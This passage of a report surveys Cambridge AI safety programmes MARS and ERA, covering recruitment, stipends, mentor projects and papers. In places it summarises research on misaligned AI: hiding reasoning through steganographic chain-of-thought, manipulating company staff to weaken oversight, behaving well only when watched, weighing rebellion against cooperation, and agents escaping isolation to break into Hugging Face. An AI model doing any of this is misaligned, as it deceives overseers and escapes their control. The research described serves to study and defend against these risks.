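CAISH designed the second round mainly for people in the UK, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London. *MARS 2.0 Application* described the ideal applicant as living in the UK or Europe. People from elsewhere could apply if they came to Cambridge for the first week and could hold meetings in European working hours, but £100 for travel would not have been enough to bring many of them.

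By the third round, CAISH cared much less about where applicants lived. In its *MARS 3.0 Participant Application*, it called living in the UK or Europe only "nice to have" and told applicants that it made little difference. It now offered up to about $500 towards long flights.

For MARS V, CAISH recruited directly in the United States. *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (Dollman, 2026) invited students at the University of Florida to apply. Dollman, who was CAISH's co-director, sent the same message to the University of South Carolina. CAISH also approached computer scientists at Purdue and the University of Southern California, and economists at Columbia. It now paid airfares and visa costs in full, removing the most obvious obstacle for Americans.

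CAISH also changed the programme's name. In spring 2025 MARS stood for "Mentorship for Alignment Research Students", but by April 2026 it stood for "Mentorship for Alignment Researchers". The new name mostly reflected existing practice, since the second round had already been open to professionals. For the third round, CAISH expected most applicants to be students but wanted more working professionals, particularly people who knew about cybersecurity or computer hardware. In its *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application*, CAISH told mentors to expect both students and early- or mid-career people.

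Cambridge undergraduates now face harder competition for places on MARS. An applicant who has just finished the Fast-Track may compete with a software engineer with several years' experience or a doctoral student from California. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) still describes MARS on the Students' Union website as connecting students with experienced researchers, and its 2026 notices were addressed to students. Students can still get in, but the programme no longer gives those from Cambridge any clear advantage.

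Choosing the best team from anywhere is reasonable, because CAISH probably gets more research from each mentor that way. But CAISH can teach Cambridge students in person throughout the year and see who turns up, which it can't do elsewhere. Students in California also have a large full-time programme nearby in Berkeley. *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* offered paid posts only to Cambridge students, but not to beginners. A beginner in Cambridge therefore has plenty of introductory material but no research programme of their own to move on to.

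### What mentors proposed for MARS V, and one project in detail

CAISH's notices to mathematicians, computer scientists and economists describe fourteen projects in total. CAISH gave each department the projects most likely to appeal to it. The notices list no University of Cambridge affiliation for any mentor, though one works at the company Cambridge Inference.

Computer scientists could work with James Lucassen of Redwood Research on a method of AI control that hands certain steps to a more trusted model. Yossi Gandelsman, of the company Reve, wanted to find out how much information language models have about their own workings, such as which layer of the network a given neuron is in. Several mathematical projects studied networks through the geometry of their internal numbers. Lawyers and economists could join Peter Salib of the University of Houston, who studies whether markets and law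 can give AI systems reasons to cooperate.

In another project for economists, which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised at Columbia, Elliott Thornley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to measure how willing leading AI systems are to take risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with the wrong aims can either accept a salary of 1 unit, which it is 90% sure to receive, or attempt a rebellion that has a 5% chance of winning it 100 units. Rebellion has the higher average reward, at 5 units against 0.9. But a cautious system might value each extra unit less than the one before. If the value it places on a reward grows with the square root of the reward, rebellion is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to it, while the salary is still worth 0.9, so it takes the salary. If developers could make AI systems cautious in this way, a system that turned out to have the wrong aims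 would have less reason to rebel.

Shivam Raval of Harvard and Luiza Corpaci of the chip company AMD had a project that CAISH advertised to both mathematicians and computer scientists. They were interested in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. An AI system can write a long proof in Lean, and people can trust the result without reading the proof. But somebody first has to translate the original statement from English into Lean, and an AI system can get the translation wrong. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one.

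Suppose an AI system has to formalise the statement that the order in which you combine two things makes no difference. The correct version is *x* · *y* = *y* · *x* for every *x* and *y*. A bad translation might use the same letter for both things and produce *x* · *x* = *x* · *x*. This is true of every operation, so Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. The system then seems to have proved something about order, although its proof doesn't show whether order matters.

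To detect such mistakes automatically, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. Raval and Corpaci proposed using equational theories, in which each statement is an equation like the ones above, and which Lean had already verified. Two equations have the same meaning if each follows from the other. For example, *x* · *x* = *y* · *z* and *x* · *y* = *z* · *w* look different but are equivalent. If the first holds for all values, then any two products both equal *x* · *x*, so they equal each other, as the second states. Replacing *y* with *x* in the second and renaming the other letters gives the first. A program that only compared the two texts would wrongly report a translation error.

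The mentors also wanted to look inside the network to find where a translation goes wrong. This required mechanistic interpretability, which CAISH had taught at its spring 2023 camp. The project called for two different skills, so CAISH described it to American computer scientists as work on detecting unfaithful translations and to Oxford mathematicians as work on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly.

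The Oxford notice appeared ten days before the 3 May deadline, and the University of Southern California published Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *[UG/MS/PhD] Summer Research Fellowship for Computer Science Students* (2026) on 27 April, six days before it. CAISH was moving strong candidates forward before the deadline, so late applicants may have been at a disadvantage.

The project would then have followed the usual route, in which Raval and Corpaci could test or interview the people who had passed the general stage and choose two to four of them. The team would prepare in June and July, meet in England in mid-July and work remotely until about the end of September. CAISH does not seem to have announced who joined, and it is too early to expect a paper.

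### What unpaid part-time work allows, and whom it excludes

Participants can do MARS alongside a degree or a job. This matters most to people who are unsure whether they want to do research, since they can find out in their evenings and weekends over a few months. Most other programmes require people to leave what they are doing. ERA's fellowship is full-time and in person for ten weeks, and LASR Labs in London is full-time for thirteen weeks.

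Those programmes pay, however. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for summer 2026. For autumn 2026, MATS, a larger programme in Berkeley and London, offered $5,000 a month, housing and $8,000 a month for computing. A MARS team has a budget of about $2,000 for the whole round. That is probably enough for experiments on small models, but it rules out many projects that need expensive models.

MARS participants are unpaid. At the mentors' rate of $30 an hour, 80 to 150 hours would be worth $2,400 to $4,500, though a student would normally earn less than a mentor. CAISH covers travel, which costs less than participants' unpaid time is worth. A student who needs a summer job can still take part at 8 hours a week, but most people would struggle to do 15 hours on top of full-time work. The programme is also difficult for parents of young children and for anyone who cannot take a week off to travel to England.

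American students may not have realised when they applied that MARS was unpaid. Of the notices to departments, only the one at Purdue says that "MARS itself isn't paid". Those at Oxford, Columbia, Florida, South Carolina and Southern California call it a fellowship and do not mention pay. CAISH's earlier announcements described the programme as volunteer work.

Someone who needs the money would be better off in a full-time programme, provided they could get in. According to the post Larkin drew on from the online forum LessWrong, the selective ones accept only 3% to 10% of applicants. The figures are rough, but part-time remote programmes are plausibly easier to get into. People who can afford to work unpaid can therefore use MARS to gain research experience, then apply for a paid place with a project to show, which gives them an advantage over applicants who couldn't afford to do the same.

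## What MARS teams have published

When the Cambridge AI Safety Hub opened the third round in spring 2025, it told applicants that previous participants had published at NeurIPS, ICML, EMNLP and ControlConf, but it did not name any of the papers. Its page for the second round had listed only EMNLP and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review.

These venues set very different standards. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and EMNLP is a leading conference on language processing. Several reviewers read each paper submitted to the main conference, the authors can reply, and NeurIPS and ICML accept roughly a quarter of submissions. The same conferences also host workshops, which are meetings of a day or so on a single topic with their own organisers. Workshop papers are usually shorter, often report unfinished work, and are accepted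 at a much higher rate. Researchers with a workshop paper at ICML sometimes say they have "published at ICML", which is loosely true. ControlConf, a meeting about AI control first held in London in March 2025, consists of talks, so speaking there is different from having a paper accepted.

Three papers acknowledge support from MARS, but only one came out early enough to be among the papers CAISH meant. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared online in June 2024 and in the main programme of NeurIPS that December. The December date may be why the second round's page, written for a November deadline, did not yet mention NeurIPS.

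The NeurIPS part of the claim therefore holds up. No known paper from ICML, EMNLP or ControlConf credits MARS, but CAISH may still be right about them, because it said only that participants had published there. That would include workshop papers and work they did with other groups. Researchers also sometimes forget to thank programmes that helped them. Still, applicants in 2025 could not have checked most of the claim, and CAISH could have settled this by listing the papers.

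The other two papers are from summer 2025. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* studies whether models trained to keep certain content out of their written reasoning learn to disguise it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* is a governance paper about how AI companies could show that their models will not manipulate company staff.

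| Paper | First posted | Conference | Round | Support from MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* | June 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, main conference | Probably the first | Introduced some of the authors; paid for computing and meetings |
| *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* | June 2025 | None confirmed | Probably MARS 2.0 | Supported seven of the authors |
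| *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* | July 2025 | None confirmed | Probably MARS 2.0 | Supported the research; Meridian helped the team meet in person |

Each paper's round is inferred from its publication date. The third round began on 7 July 2025, so a paper that appeared in June or mid-July almost certainly came from the second. The list is a minimum, with nothing from the third round, which ran until late September 2025, the fourth, which followed that winter, or the group projects that CAISH supervised before MARS existed.

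### Proving that a network works

People usually measure a neural network's accuracy by testing it on a sample of inputs. A network that gets 990 out of 1,000 right will probably do about as well on similar inputs, but this isn't certain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* examines whether researchers can use an understanding of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

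Running the network on every possible input is always one way to prove this. If the network reads a list of four numbers, each of which can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and a computer can check them all. But the number of possible inputs multiplies with every extra item, and no computer could run a language model on every possible page of text. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the network treats them alike. The paper's idea is that mechanistic interpretability can supply that reason.

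The researchers trained small, single-layer transformers to find the largest number in a list, using four list lengths and 151 random seeds (training runs that each began from different random numbers). Nearly all the computation happens in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each item in the list contributes to the answer. The trained networks attend far more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

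An idealised version of such a network shows how this knowledge shortens a proof.

1. The network gives each number a score, and a number with score *s* receives a share of attention proportional to *e*ˢ. Suppose the score goes up by 2 for each step up the number line, so that 41 scores 2 more than 40.
2. Take any list of four whose largest number is 41. The hardest case is the one in which 41 appears once and the other three numbers are all 40. The share of attention on 41 is then *e*² / (*e*² + 3), or about 0.71. Smaller rivals, or a second 41, can only increase it.
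3. Suppose the network copies perfectly, so that each number's final score equals its share of attention. Then 41 always scores at least 0.71 and no other number can score more than 0.29. The network gives the right answer on every list whose largest number is 41.
4. The same check works for each of the other possible largest numbers. Sixty-four checks have replaced nearly 17 million runs.

A trained network is messier than this. Its scores rise unevenly, and copying one number slightly raises the scores of others. A proof about a trained network has to use its actual internal numbers and put a limit on the effect of everything the tidy description leaves out. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much they check by computation and how much they get from understanding the network. They ran the checks by computer and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy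 it guaranteed.

Short proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy. They also seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network, because a proof can skip a computation only if its author knows what the result must look like. Proofs based on a more faithful understanding of the network guaranteed higher accuracy. This gives researchers a way to grade explanations of a network. If two explanations are equally plausible but only one yields a short proof with a good guarantee, there is reason to prefer that one.

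The main difficulty reported in the paper is what it calls compounding structureless errors. In the example above, the right answer leads by about 0.42 in the worst case. Suppose the description leaves out five small effects, each of which could reduce that lead by up to 0.1. In reality they might mostly cancel out and never reduce it by more than 0.2 in total. But without more information about them, a proof must assume that all five reduce the lead by the full 0.1 at once. That is 0.5 in total, so the proof can no longer guarantee the answer. Calculating the combined effect exactly would restore the guarantee but make the proof longer. Larger networks have many more stages at which such omitted effects can build up, which makes the method hard to extend to anything like a commercial language model. The paper's evidence comes entirely from tiny networks with a very simple task.

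MARS contributed only part of this work. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, funded the project and is credited in the acknowledgements with making the work "possible at all". Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the initial support and advised throughout. Two shared workplaces for AI safety researchers, Constellation and FAR Labs, hosted some of the authors. The project already had a funder and a direction, so the paper would probably still exist in some form without MARS, perhaps with fewer students on it.

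### A harder part of the network

The networks that find the largest number lack multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a component of most transformers. In the simplest MLPs, each unit, or neuron, adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. The cut-off at zero makes MLPs powerful but hard to summarise, since a neuron can switch on for one input and off for a nearly identical one.

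Four of the same researchers took up this problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which is follow-up work and not a fourth confirmed MARS paper. They studied networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers had used this task so often that it had become a standard test. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what algorithm such a network follows, but not how its MLP carries out its part. Zhong and colleagues then found that networks can learn either of two algorithms, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", and described the MLP by listing its output for every input. Such a list is accurate, but it is no shorter than what it describes and becomes impractical to make as the numbers get bigger.

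The new paper's answer is that the MLP approximately calculates an integral, the area under a curve. The relevant fact about ReLU is the following identity, in which φ runs once around the circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(φ + *s*)) · cos(2φ + *t*) dφ = ⅔ cos(2*s* − *t*)

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is an angle of 30°. To add 9 and 5, the network uses half the angle of their sum, *s* = 15° × 14 = 210°. The score for an answer *c* uses *t* = 30° × *c*, so the right-hand side of the identity becomes ⅔ cos(30° × (14 − *c*)). This is largest when 14 − *c* is a multiple of 12, which happens when *c* = 2. The identity therefore gives the correct answer the highest score without subtracting 12.

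The network can't calculate an integral exactly, but it can approximate one by adding up rectangles. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies the height of one rectangle under the curve. For the right answer, the true area is ⅔, or about 0.67. Eight evenly spaced neurons, one of them at the peak of the curve, give 0.79, and sixteen give 0.69. A network with more neurons gets closer to the true area.

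If the network uses only one such wave, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. The correct hour, 2, gets a cosine of 1, and the neighbouring hour, 3, gets cos 30° = 0.87. A second wave that goes round five times as fast gives hour 3 a value of cos 150° = −0.87, so the two waves together give hour 3 a total of zero and hour 2 a total of 2. Networks trained on clock arithmetic use several frequencies.

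This matters for proofs because mathematicians have good ways to put an upper limit on the error when rectangles are used to approximate an area. A proof can use such a limit instead of running the MLP on every pair of numbers. The researchers set out to get a useful guarantee in time proportional to the number of adjustable numbers in the MLP, which is about as fast as possible, since even reading those numbers once takes that long. The result extends the first paper's approach to a component it had left out. But clock arithmetic has an unusually neat mathematical solution, and the MLPs in a language model, which have to deal with everything people write about, probably don't calculate anything so tidy.

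### A safety case for manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* is about AI companies that use their newest models internally, often before anyone else has access to them. Employees at these companies decide what a model is allowed to do and check its work. A model with the wrong aims might try to weaken that oversight by influencing the employees.

The paper starts from evidence that current models can already be persuasive, citing an experiment in which conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The persuasion in that experiment was benign and the facts supported the AI's position, so it does not directly show that a model could talk a wary engineer into a bad decision. The paper also points out that people are often the weakest part of a secure system, and argues that companies have nevertheless paid little attention to this risk.

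The paper's proposed remedy is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and the railways have long used safety cases. The company must make the argument, and a regulator or senior manager checks it for flaws. The paper sets out three ways a company could argue that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of manipulation, and the kind of evidence each would need.

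The first argument is inability, meaning the model isn't good enough at manipulation to cause serious harm. A company could test this in experiments with volunteers. If the model tried to manipulate 100 volunteers and failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a 3% rate would produce 100 failures in a row about one time in twenty. At a company where 2,000 employees talk to the model, 3% is 60 people, and the model might need to manipulate only one of them if that person had enough authority. The company would therefore need far larger trials, and it would have to assume that the volunteers resemble its staff.

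The second argument is control, the claim that the company's safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to manipulate people. The third is trustworthiness, the claim that the model would not try, whatever its abilities. This is the most appealing argument and the hardest to support. A model may behave well in every test because it has the right aims, or because it has the wrong ones and behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. Researchers cannot reliably tell these apart from behaviour alone.

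A company could combine the arguments by multiplying their probabilities, but this is only valid if the three are unrelated. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the model would try to manipulate staff, a 20% chance that it is good enough to succeed and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. But a model that intends to manipulate people also has a reason to hide how good it is at it, so for such a model the tests may be misleading and the chance that it is good enough might be 60%. With the same tests, the risk would then be 0.6%, three times as high.

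The paper is presented as the first systematic method for including manipulation in AI companies' safety decisions. That may be right, but it is a framework with no experiments of its own. It also has the usual weakness of safety cases in a field without strong regulators, which is that the company that wants to use the model writes the argument. The paper will be useful if a company can write such a case and an outsider can find the flaws in it.

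### Who did the work

The manipulation paper is close to what CAISH says a MARS project should be. Four people, listed as RD, MD, JW and LL, wrote it, and two others, EJY and JRB, came up with the project and provided guidance and editing. This matches a full team of four with two mentors. At 8 to 15 hours a week for thirteen weeks, a team of four would have worked 416 to 780 hours during the round, or roughly ten to twenty weeks of full-time work for one person. That seems enough for most of a paper without experiments. The paper appeared about three months after the round ended, and the team probably finished and revised it after April.

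Work on the June 2025 paper about models' written reasoning was divided differently. MARS supported seven of the people involved. Four of them ran one of the three sets of experiments, and the other three supervised them and wrote most of the text. Two researchers from MATS ran the other two sets with their own adviser. This way, a team working one day a week could contribute to a substantial experimental paper without having to produce all of it.

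EJY supervised both of the 2025 papers. With so few papers confirmed, this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect of a programme with part-time beginners and outside mentors. Mentors choose a question that a team can answer in three months, and some spend extra weeks on the writing after the round ends. CAISH's hourly pay covers the first week and the weekly meetings but not this extra writing, which a mentor who wants the publication will do anyway.

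At least one former participant seems to have become a mentor. The LL of the manipulation paper is probably Lindley Lentati, of the company Cambridge Inference. According to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's notice at Purdue, Lentati offered a MARS V project in 2026 on detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training.

MARS V could also produce more governance papers. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited economists at Columbia to work with Michelle Nie, of the Center for a New American Security, on whether Australia could use its clean energy plans to attract data centres and so gain influence over international AI policy. Clarissa Koh Cai Lin, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted a team to find out which promises about AI, such as safety testing or limits on computing power, outsiders could verify with existing tools. Kevin Wei of RAND proposed a more experimental study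 of which penalties, if any, would deter an AI agent. If these teams take as long as those of 2025, their first papers should appear around the end of the year.

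## The ERA fellowship and its move from all existential risks to AI

ERA pays its fellows to do research full-time in Cambridge for eight to ten weeks, whereas MARS participants do their research alongside a degree or a job. The fellowship has kept this basic design since the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) first ran it in 2021. Fellows used to work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, but since 2024 the main fellowship has accepted only AI projects.

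### The fellowship when it covered every existential risk

For summer 2022 CERI offered ten weeks in Cambridge with a £5,600 stipend, a free college room, food and travel. It hoped for 20 to 30 fellows and particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply. The programme had streams for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change, and *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) introduced a fifth for projects that fitted none of these. CERI expected about ten fellows in the AI stream, working on either alignment or governance.

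CERI received more than 650 applications for about 24 places and accepted fewer than 4% of applicants. Applicants mainly answered essay questions, and those who did well had a short interview. In a comment on Shiralkar's December 2022 post announcing ERA, a reader called Rina complained that people she knew had spent over five hours on such applications and received no feedback. Moritz von Knebel, who had won a place and later worked for ERA, replied that writing a proposal had sharpened his ideas and that he would have thought the time well spent even if CERI had rejected him. Shiralkar added that CERI had designed the form partly to teach applicants about existential risks, and that several applicants said they had learned from it.

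ERA now expects the first stage of its application to take about two hours. If 650 people each spent that long, they spent 1,300 hours in total, or about 37 working weeks, applying for 24 places that provided 240 weeks of research. This seems reasonable if the essays help ERA choose better fellows, though rejected applicants put in nearly all of the hours.

In 2023 ERA took over the programme and shortened it to eight weeks (3 July to 25 August). It replaced the stipend with a salary equivalent to £31,200 a year and kept the free accommodation. ERA selected 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). Their subjects included climate tipping points, new designs for AI systems and catastrophic biological risks. One fellow, a PhD student at the University of Leicester, was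 studying American nuclear weapons strategy.

The 2021 cohort was probably much smaller. In July 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) gave an expected total of over 60 fellows supported by the end of that summer. The 2022 and 2023 cohorts included about 55 of them, which leaves perhaps six to fifteen for the first year.

### Why ERA dropped the other risks

When ERA opened applications for summer 2024, it announced that the fellowship would now cover only AI safety and governance. It wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology", and it referred people interested in other existential risks to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

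Von Knebel, by then a former research manager at ERA, asked in the comments what had changed, since AI had already fitted that description in 2023. ERA gave two main reasons. The first was its comparative advantage in AI. It had partners in Cambridge who worked on AI, and it shared the Meridian office with CAISH and several independent AI safety projects, so good mentors and research managers were nearby. The second, which ERA called more crucial, was the record of its alumni. Four of the six alumni stories it had highlighted were about fellows who continued with AI safety projects. ERA thought that people early in their careers could make a difference sooner in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change. It added that the other risks mattered as much as before.

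Von Knebel was not persuaded. He pointed out that the AI expertise had been in Cambridge for years, and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was also a good partner nearby, which by the same logic would be a reason to cover more risks. He also thought the comparison of alumni was unfair because, as he remembered it, there had been many more AI fellows, they had been more senior on average, and more jobs had opened up in AI than in nuclear or climate work. He asked whether ERA would publish a new account of how the programme was supposed to reduce risk.

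A former fellow who had managed ERA's climate research made similar points, adding that it was too early to judge the climate fellows because there had been only seven, and only three of them had been available for work for more than three months. The former fellow also reported that three-quarters of the 2022 fellows in one of the subjects outside AI already had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, and thought that Cambridge's real strength was bringing people from different subjects together, while London might suit a purely AI programme better.

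ERA's count of alumni stories is weak evidence even without these objections. Organisations don't pick success stories at random, and even a random pick could easily favour AI. If 10 of 24 fellows had worked on AI, as CERI planned for 2022, six fellows picked at random would include at least four AI fellows about one time in six.

The climate manager also gave a better argument for ERA's decision than ERA did, which was that AI safety had more jobs for talented junior people than comparable work on the other risks. Whether this favours the change depends on how many fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship, and if jobs are plentiful, they might have found them anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 of 10 AI fellows enter the field and 6 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship has then added 2 people, or 0.2 per fellow. If 3 of 5 climate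 fellows enter their field and only 1 would have done so otherwise, it has also added 2 people, but this is 0.4 per fellow, even though a smaller share of the climate fellows entered their field. The climate manager had seen a few rejected AI applicants go into similar work, but still thought, on balance and without much confidence, that the argument favoured AI.

Nobody in the discussion could settle this, and ERA did not reply again in the thread. Shiralkar had earlier said that CERI, with so many applicants, might have selected people already involved with existential risks. If so, the programme probably influenced their career choices less than it would have influenced newcomers'.

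In 2024 ERA was careful not to rank the risks, although it could have argued that AI was the most urgent. It made a more direct case for focusing on AI in August 2026, when it announced the next round. ERA wrote that the next two to three years could be critical for reducing risks from the most advanced AI systems, and that too few people were training researchers who could work on both technical and policy questions. If ERA is right, these are much stronger reasons to concentrate on AI than the supply of mentors in Cambridge.

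### The rounds from 2024 to 2027

| Round | Dates | Weeks | Fellows | Applicants | Subjects | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | July to September | 10 | About 24 | Over 650 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate, miscellaneous | £560 a week and free lodging |
| Summer 2023 | 3 July to 25 August | 8 | 31 | Over 600 | The same five | £600 a week and free lodging |
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 23 August | 8 | Unknown | Unknown | AI only | £656 a week and free lodging |
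| Summer 2025 | 29 June to 24 August | 8 | 30 | Unknown | 9 technical, 12 governance, 9 technical governance | Amount unknown, expenses paid |
| Winter 2026 | 2 February to 27 March | 8 | 26 | Unknown | 9 technical, 7 governance, 10 technical governance | £656 a week and free lodging |
| Summer 2026 | 6 July to 11 September | 10 | 24 | Unknown | 7 technical, 9 governance, 8 technical governance | Unknown |
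| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 26 March | 10 | 30–35 planned | Unknown | The same three tracks, 8–12 fellows each | £1,000 a week, lodging not provided |

The fellow numbers from 2025 onwards are counts of the people on ERA's website, so they exclude anyone who asked to be left off. Cohorts have stayed at roughly 25 to 30 fellows throughout, and ERA has grown by running more rounds. It ran two in 2026, and a third is due to start in January. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* claims more than 200 fellows across all its programmes.

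ERA has since brought back biosecurity in a narrower form. In autumn 2025, ERA and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a student-facing group, opened a separate eight-week fellowship on biological threats that advances in AI could make worse. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invited people from biology, public health, policy and machine learning. ERA planned a second round for the same dates as the main fellowship, and it ran for ten weeks from 6 July 2026. Its fellows had support from ERA's research managers, according to *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, a listing for graduate students by EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium. The climate manager had found it useful to have fellows from different fields around, and running the two programmes side by side restores some of that mix. People who want to work on nuclear war or climate change still cannot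 apply to ERA unless their project also concerns AI.

The fellows have become older and more experienced. In 2022 more than 60% were undergraduates. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, of whom four appear to be undergraduates, or five counting a Cambridge student on an integrated master's degree. The cohort included a former adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister, someone who had spent a decade at Google and someone with over 15 years in universities, journalism and the United Nations. ERA still accepts anyone over 18 and does not require formal research experience. CERI had singled out undergraduates, but ERA now describes the fellowship as useful to researchers at any career stage and to established professionals.

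### From application to final presentation

Applications for ERA's winter 2027 fellowship closed on 13 September 2026. According to its *About the Fellowship*, ERA invites roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview. It then gives those it likes best a shorter second interview and contacts their references at the same time. Second interviews were due in early October, so ERA has probably not made its final choices yet.

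ERA tells applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility" above all else. Applicants should therefore show how they reached a conclusion and admit what they don't know. For example, an applicant who argues for international inspections of data centres could explain which step of the argument might fail. Applicants cannot apply as a team, but ERA will try to connect accepted fellows who want to work together.

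In MARS, mentors propose projects and pick a team, whereas ERA selects fellows first and then looks for a mentor who suits each one's question. This leaves fellows freer to choose their own subject, but ERA has to find two or three dozen suitable experts within a few months. Fellows can suggest mentors, but their research manager makes the final match. Mentors come from universities, policy institutes, government and AI companies, including the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Google DeepMind.

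A mentor gives each fellow feedback in a weekly one-hour call, about ten hours over the ten weeks, and advises on where to publish. Mentors earned £40 an hour in 2022, according to CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. At that rate, a fellow's mentor would cost about £400, a small fraction of what the fellow receives. Research managers keep projects on course and, if they know the subject, comment on the research itself. In 2023 there were seven of them for 31 fellows.

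Fellows have a desk in the centre of Cambridge and lunch together. ERA expects them to attend in person, though it sometimes lets a fellow work remotely. It also provides what it calls a "generous compute budget" for experiments, but gives no figure. In 2025 it hosted more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks, about six events a week. It also held an event on AI policy at the House of Lords and a two-day conference in London on technical AI governance. Fellows who went to everything would have had noticeably less time for their projects.

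At the end, each fellow presents at a symposium and submits something in writing, which can be an academic paper, a policy brief, a check of someone else's experiment, working software or a plan for a new organisation. Shiralkar told Trinity College in 2023 that publication was not the main aim and that she wanted fellows to become "more impactful researchers". ERA now offers its best fellows funded full-time posts of six months or more to continue their work. Eight or ten weeks is a short time to choose a question, learn the methods and get a result, so these posts may matter more to the quality of the research than the two weeks ERA added to the fellowship in 2026.

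### The three tracks

CERI divided its AI stream into alignment and governance. ERA has since added technical AI governance as a separate track between the two.

The technical AI safety track covers ways to test AI systems, understand how they work and keep them under control. In summer 2026 Nicholas Grabar had a project called "Hidden-State Decoding of Evaluation Awareness". An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Testers can see this if the model writes it down in its reasoning. Grabar was asking, roughly, whether researchers can tell from the model's internal numbers that it has recognised a test when it doesn't write this down. If they can, they will know which test results to distrust.

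On the AI governance track, Bella Willhite studied who should know when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, fail at one company. Other companies could avoid the same failure if they heard about it, but a company has reasons to keep quiet, and a detailed report might help an attacker. The question was topical that summer because in July, agents that OpenAI was testing got round their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ERA described the incident in its announcement for winter 2027.

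Technical AI governance is about measurement and enforcement. Joshua Obayomi, an undergraduate at the University of Warwick, asked whether reinforcement learning lowers the cost of distributed training. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections, and inspectors can find a site that large. But in reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into letting a model attempt tasks, which separate sites can do without exchanging much data. If developers can cheaply spread training over many small sites, rules that depend on finding large sites will work less well.

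ERA does not separate the tracks very strictly. For example, its summer 2026 list puts a project on British labour policy under technical governance, although nothing in the project's title is technical. With 8 to 12 fellows per track, ERA probably cares more about balanced groups than exact labels.

### Pay compared with Anthropic and OpenAI

For winter 2026, ERA offered a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year, the same as in 2024, according to the copy of its advert in Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. This works out at £656.25 a week, or £5,250 for the eight weeks. Accommodation was free.

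For winter 2027 the stipend is £10,000 for ten weeks, or £1,000 a week. That is £343.75 (52%) more per week than before, but fellows now have to pay for their own housing. On its home page ERA still offers to cover lodging, but in its more detailed answers to applicants it says that it provides none and that the stipend includes money for it. A fellow who finds a room for less than the weekly increase is better off. Most rooms in shared houses in Cambridge cost less than that, though a ten-week let can be expensive and hard to find. ERA helps fellows look for housing together.

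The AI companies' own fellowships have much more money. Anthropic paid fellows in Britain £2,310 a week for four months in its 2026 cohorts, about £40,000 in total. That weekly rate is 2.3 times ERA's new rate and 3.5 times its winter 2026 rate, though ERA's fellows had free rooms that winter. Business Today reported that Anthropic also provided roughly $15,000 a month for computing.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, nearly 21 weeks. OpenAI promised a monthly stipend and help with computing but did not announce amounts, so its pay cannot be compared with ERA's. Fellows must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset, and do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

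A strong programmer with offers from both Anthropic and ERA would give up a lot of money by choosing ERA. ERA may still suit people who want to pick their own question, since Anthropic's safety fellows work on projects that fit the company's research priorities. It may also suit people who want to study how governments should regulate AI companies and would rather not be paid by one. Anthropic now has a track for economics and policy too, so ERA is less distinctive in that area than it used to be.

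### How many fellows are Cambridge students

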